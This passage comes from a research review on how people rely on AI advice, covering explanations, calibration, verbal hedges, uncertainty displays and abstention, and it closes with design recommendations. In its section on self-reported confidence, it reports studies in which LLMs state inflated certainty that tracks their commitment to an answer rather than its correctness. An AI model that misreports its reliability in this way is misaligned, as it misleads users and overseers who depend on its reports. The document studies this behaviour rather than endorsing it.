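Explanations could in principle correct both over-reliance and under-reliance, because people could check the reasoning and follow only well-supported advice. Earlier experiments found little evidence of this. Mishra and colleagues review 2021 research by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI predictions improved people's performance, but that adding explanations made no further difference. In the logic experiment by He and colleagues, highlighting the phrases that most influenced the AI's answer also had no clear benefit.

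Most of that research used older systems, whose explanations often consisted of highlighted words or lists of important factors. Mishra and colleagues tested explanations in ordinary language from GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the prices in 16 real advertisements were reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had decided the right answers. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

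Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on details such as mileage and age. Half of the participants saw explanations for the verdicts they received.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 62% |
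| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Participants who saw everything answered more questions correctly than those who saw only the overall verdict, mainly because they followed the AI more often. They followed correct advice about 13 percentage points more often than incorrect advice, compared with about 12 points for those who saw only the overall verdict. All four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the AI. If the AI had been less accurate than the participants, following it more often in this way would have lowered their scores.

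Across both versions of the verdicts, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not statistically significant. Explanations may help a little with right advice and do no harm with wrong advice. But the experiment included much less wrong advice than right advice, so harm would have been harder to detect.

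The separate verdicts affected people only when the verdicts agreed. Showing matching verdicts raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but reduced the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no sign that the AI was right, because the researchers had kept its accuracy at 75% whether or not the two verdicts matched. Both verdicts also came from the same LLM, so they could easily share a mistake.

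Showing people the separate verdicts had almost no effect when the verdicts disagreed. People may not have known how to interpret the disagreement, since the explanations covered each verdict separately and not why the two differed. Ignoring the disagreement did no harm in this experiment because it wasn't a sign of error, but with other systems it might be a useful warning.

Participants saw the advice from the start, without first answering on their own, so some of them would have agreed with the AI even without its advice. This doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, because what each person saw was randomly assigned. The experiment had no human advisor, but people might well respond in the same way to two human appraisers who had trained together and had the same blind spots.

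Mishra and colleagues suggest that the extra information did not help because it described the AI's reasoning without giving people new evidence about the car. A buyer can find an explanation sensible and still be unable to tell whether the price is right. Explanations seem more useful when they reveal something people can check. In an earlier experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite, inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. Koch describes work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's decisions about what to delegate by showing how the AI's reasoning differed from their own.

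The demand experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues fit this pattern. Their participants learned which information the algorithm used, so they could work out what it was missing. Similarly, a car buyer who learns that an AI was not given the service history has a specific reason to deviate from its advice if that history shows a serious fault.

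## How AI systems should communicate uncertainty

Explanations have rarely helped people tell right AI advice from wrong. A more direct approach is to show how likely each answer is to be right. A chatbot might attach a percentage to its answer, begin with "I'm not sure, but", colour the doubtful words, or decline to answer. Each of these helps only if the system's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and people rely more on the confident answers.

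Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It marks 75 answers as confident and the other 25 as doubtful. Without the system, its user would get 60 right.

| | User follows all 100 answers | User follows the confident answers and works out the doubtful ones alone |
|---|---|---|
| Informative marks (72 of the 75 confident answers and 8 of the 25 doubtful ones are right) | 80 right | 87 right |
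| Uninformative marks (60 of the 75 and 20 of the 25 are right) | 80 right | 75 right |

If the marks are informative, a user who answers the questions marked doubtful alone keeps 72 of the AI's right answers and adds 15, for a total of 87. If the marks are uninformative, the same user loses 20 of the AI's right answers and adds 15, for a total of 75. A user who ignores the marks gets 80 right in both cases.

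The total of 87 also depends on the user answering the doubtful questions better than the AI. If those questions are hard for everyone and the user gets only 6 of the 25 right, the total falls to 78, and the user would do better to follow the AI.

### Calibration and discrimination

If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

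expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

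A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the example system gave every answer 80% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but its AUC would be 0.5 and nobody could use the number to decide which answers to check. If it instead gave the 75 confident answers 99% and the 25 doubtful ones 90%, with the informative marks from the table, its calibration error would be about 17 percentage points, but its AUC would be 0.875. The developer could fix the calibration by measuring how often each kind of answer is right and changing the labels to 96% and 32%. Changing the label couldn't raise the AUC of the system that gives 80% every time, because all its answers would still have the same confidence.

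LLMs have some useful information about their own accuracy. They produce text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so on a multiple-choice question, the probability of "A" rather than "B", "C" or "D" measures internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that internal confidence had an AUC in distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two older LLMs, and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini on short-answer questions. But chatbots don't normally display these probabilities.

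### What models report about their own confidence

The simplest alternative is to ask the chatbot how sure it is. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested how informative the reply is. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence on a labelled scale or from 0 to 100. Later, it was given its answer again and had to choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know".

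Kumaran first tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without extended reasoning. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.62–0.80, depending on the model and the test. When the models rated their own confidence, the AUC was only 0.53–0.65 for the labelled scale and 0.51–0.68 for the 0–100 scores, in some cases barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

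The reported confidence predicted whether the model would later give its answer to the user better than it predicted whether that answer was correct. The median AUC gap was 0.13 for the labelled scale and 0.20 for the 0–100 scores, but only 0.02 for the probabilities. Kumaran concludes that reported confidence mostly reflects commitment, the model's tendency to give an answer rather than withhold it.

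One possible objection is that a model may simply withhold any answer it has rated low, so its rating would predict the decision well even if that rating were just a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that the probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but had almost no relationship with correctness. This dispute hardly matters for users, because reported confidence is a poor guide to correctness on either account.

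The pattern also held in four reasoning models: a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B, and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning turned on. Extended reasoning therefore doesn't seem to fix the problem.

AI models often report inflated confidence. On one test, more than 98% of Gemma 4's confidence scores were exactly 100, although all four models tested got fewer than half the questions right. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) found that the amount of inflation depends on the answer format. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles without enough information for a definite answer. For example, if a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, it may or may not be in the blue one. On 300 such puzzles, the model expressed false certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% of the time when it could reply "I don't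 know", and 80% of the time when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

Some of that 80% may come from an ambiguous question, since a model could be certain that the puzzle has no definite answer. Mazzaccara and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that larger models that reason before answering are less overconfident. Still, the numerical score was far less reliable here than the word "might", although it looks more precise.

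In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied confidence expressed in words rather than scores. They tested seven models on five sets of difficult problems and compared how decisive the models' written reasoning sounded with three estimates of their internal confidence. Training models to reason did not make their wording match their internal confidence more closely, and prompts that had helped ordinary LLMs mostly did not help reasoning models.

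On a test of expert-level questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 6% right, but its wording scored 0.68 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. All three estimates of its internal confidence were also between 0.65 and 0.73, so wording that matched its internal confidence perfectly would still have misled readers about how accurate its answers were. Many individual steps of its reasoning may have been right, however, which would justify some of the decisive wording.

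### Training models to hedge

Training can bring a model's wording closer to its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had models answer each of several thousand questions ten times. They treated the share of responses consistent with an answer as the model's confidence in it. They then rewrote the answer with a phrase that people associate with that probability, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "very likely" for 80–90%. They trained the model on the rewritten answers so that it would hedge appropriately without having to answer ten times.

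A score of 0.5 means no relationship between wording and confidence, and 1 means a perfect match. Training raised the OLMo 2 13B model's score from 0.52 to 0.78, whereas asking it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions. Training reduced answer accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

However, if a model gives the same false answer ten times, this method teaches it to call that answer certain. Accurate hedges can also produce odd replies. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley, which conveys low confidence but is little use to someone who wanted the director's name.

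### How people judge an LLM's answers

In the first of Steyvers and colleagues' two experiments, 122 people read an LLM's answers to questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The table compares how well the participants' estimates and the model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
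|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people were only slightly better than chance at telling which of the LLMs' answers were right. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the LLMs' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of that overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the LLMs answered only 50–63% correctly, and someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

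The second experiment varied the explanations, and 179 other people judged them. Some answers began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations were long, short or missing. People adjusted their estimates to the wording, as they should, but they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The length did not help them judge the answers, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. This may partly explain why people trusted the chatbot in the donation experiment, where it wrote about eight times as much as the human advisors.

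The hedges in this experiment appeared regardless of the model's internal confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where they matched by chance. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with the LLMs' ordinary explanations.

Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the LLM 82% of the time. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. No participant used a system whose hedges consistently matched its confidence, so none could learn to rely on the hedges.

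### The effect of particular phrases

Small changes in an answer's wording can make a large difference to whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases.

| Beginning of the answer | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
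| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the listed percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is large for two phrases that mean nearly the same thing. A developer who chose between them for style could unintentionally change how people use the system.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on medical questions with 404 people, some of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. These participants followed fewer wrong answers and were more accurate as a result. An impersonal hedge like "there is uncertainty, but" was less effective, according to a summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio,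 Pan and Wang, 2026).

That benefit depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. As AI systems become more accurate, hedging every answer does more harm.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A long answer may contain both well-established and doubtful claims, and a single uncertainty score hides the difference. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail would help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or doubtful words highlighted in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

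| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, and people seem to have accepted both more right answers and more wrong ones. Perhaps the unmarked words looked as though someone had checked them. The red shading showed only how improbable each word was as a continuation of the text, not whether the claim was false.

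Another unwanted effect of scores for each step was that people clicked a link on only 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the scores. That would be sensible if the scores were accurate, but the researchers chose them to represent current systems, which are often overconfident, rather than for accuracy.

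Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual design, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences.

### Percentages, labels and sources

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared displays on a much larger scale. They showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator, a label of high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, or source icons with wording that suggested high or low confidence.

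People trusted the chatbot most when the indicator was a simple label and least when it was a percentage, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, but the answer's correctness had a very large effect.

Before that, people were poor at spotting mistakes. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. The average rating was 3.62 with a low-confidence indicator and 3.77 with a high-confidence one, so the indicator influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right.

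Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. This was a good way to measure how people respond to confidence indicators, but it can't show how much an accurate indicator would help. Participants also rated a single screenshot and did not have to act on the advice.

People lost more trust on average after seeing high confidence (0.57 points on the five-point scale) than after seeing low confidence (0.41 points), counting right and wrong answers together. Confident witnesses similarly lose more credibility when they make a mistake. But the study's participants learned the right answer immediately, and a chatbot's users will penalize a confident mistake only if they discover it.

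Interviews with eight AI users suggest why percentages may not work well. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again.

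### Withholding advice

An AI system can also give no advice when it is uncertain, which researchers call abstention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention affected 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several worse ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their choice.

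The AI gave one group advice on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the experiment. On the last two decisions, it advised both groups to switch to a good alternative. The table shows how often they switched.

| How participants saw themselves | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Financial experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
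| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between experts and non-experts (p = 0.016), although the decrease among non-experts was not significant by itself. Experts were defined here as the people who rated their own financial skills most highly. The accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how they responded to abstention.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-described experts from becoming less receptive to the advice. When their first answers were wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted its advice 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

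Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires experts, who have to keep comparing it with their own opinions. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 rather than 2.6 on a five-point scale). However, the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose, so something else must explain most of the increase.

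The experts who always received advice may have grown tired of pointless advice in particular. On the two decisions where the other group got no advice, the AI recommended an alternative even to people who had already chosen a good option. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who experienced more disagreements later accepted less advice, but they could check this only in a small group.

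The AI abstained at random, and the advice it gave was always good. The experiment therefore shows how people react to an advisor that sometimes abstains, but not whether abstention protects them from bad advice. It also does not measure the value of the correct answers that a more cautious system would withhold.

### Uncertain advice from people

An AI system that admits doubt may lose users, but research on human advisors suggests that this depends on how it expresses the doubt. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event. People rated advisors who said they were "not sure" below confident ones. But they did not mark advisors down for giving a range of outcomes or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another.

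An advisor can sound confident while giving uncertain advice, for example by stating firmly that the chance of rain is 70%. When people had to choose between advisors, most favoured the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. But they objected when a confident-sounding advisor added the word "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested advice that included confidence intervals, such as a forecast of 50 with a likely range of 40 to 60. In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

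These results seem to conflict with those of Warren and colleagues, whose participants trusted the chatbot least when it gave a percentage. The type of question may explain the difference. Even the best forecaster can't be certain about tomorrow's weather, so a 70% forecast doesn't suggest incompetence. But the dose of a common drug has a known answer, so 30% confidence suggests the advisor doesn't know it. Neither set of studies gave people the same uncertain advice from a human and an AI, so they can't show whether people judge uncertainty more harshly when it comes from an AI.

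### Recommendations for designers

Developers should measure a system's confidence instead of asking the system for it. They can use the probabilities the system assigns to its answers, or the agreement between repeated answers, and test these measures on questions with known answers. In Kumaran's results, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' own confidence ratings did. But generating ten answers to check one takes about ten times as much computing. Neither method detects a mistake that the model makes consistently, and a measure that works on trivia questions may not work on medical ones.

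The threshold for hedging should depend on how well users would do without the advice. Suppose the developer of the earlier system, which gets 80 of 100 answers right, makes it more cautious. It now marks 50 answers as doubtful, including 18 of its 20 mistakes, one more than the less cautious version caught. But 32 of the 50 doubtful answers are right, and a user who answers those 50 questions alone gets only 30 right. The user's total falls from 87 to 78, which is worse than the 80 they would get by following every answer. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar drawback, in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more right answers.

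A warning should also give people a practical next step. Steyvers and colleagues' participants got better at estimating the LLM's accuracy, but their answers didn't improve because they didn't know the subject. A warning about a drug answer could link to the relevant page of the drug's official instructions or suggest asking a pharmacist. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that identifies doubtful passages, explains the concern and suggests responses. Participants checked long answers more efficiently with it than with simple confidence marks, and found the work less demanding. But only 18 people took part, and people in a hurry may skip even a convenient check.

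If Gaertig and Simmons's results also apply to AI, a chatbot can give forecasts as a probability or a range with little risk of putting people off. For factual questions, the evidence better supports a first-person hedge, provided the chatbot uses it only on answers that are likely to be wrong. Any percentage should come with a plain explanation, such as "about 8 in 10 answers like this are right". This would address the confusion in Warren and colleagues' interviews, although they did not test that wording.

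AI systems should keep uncertain answers short unless the extra text gives people something to check. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers increased people's confidence without improving their judgement. But cutting too much could remove the detail that would have revealed a mistake. For example, a wrong dose is easier to catch if the answer includes the patient's weight or the source the dose is based on.

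Abstention seems most suitable for professionals who are tired of unnecessary advice. An AI system that reads scans, for example, could give no advice when it has little to add. For the public, a hedged answer with a referral may be safer than no answer, since they may have nothing better to rely on. Adjusting the system to users' own views of their expertise would be risky, because an overconfident amateur would get less help than an equally skilled but more modest one.

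Developers should test any uncertainty display with both right and wrong answers, and measure what people decide, not only how much they trust the system. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the displays changed how often people agreed, how much they checked and how confident they felt, but none improved the final answers. Such tests cost more than a survey because researchers need to know the right answers and recruit enough people to detect a small improvement.
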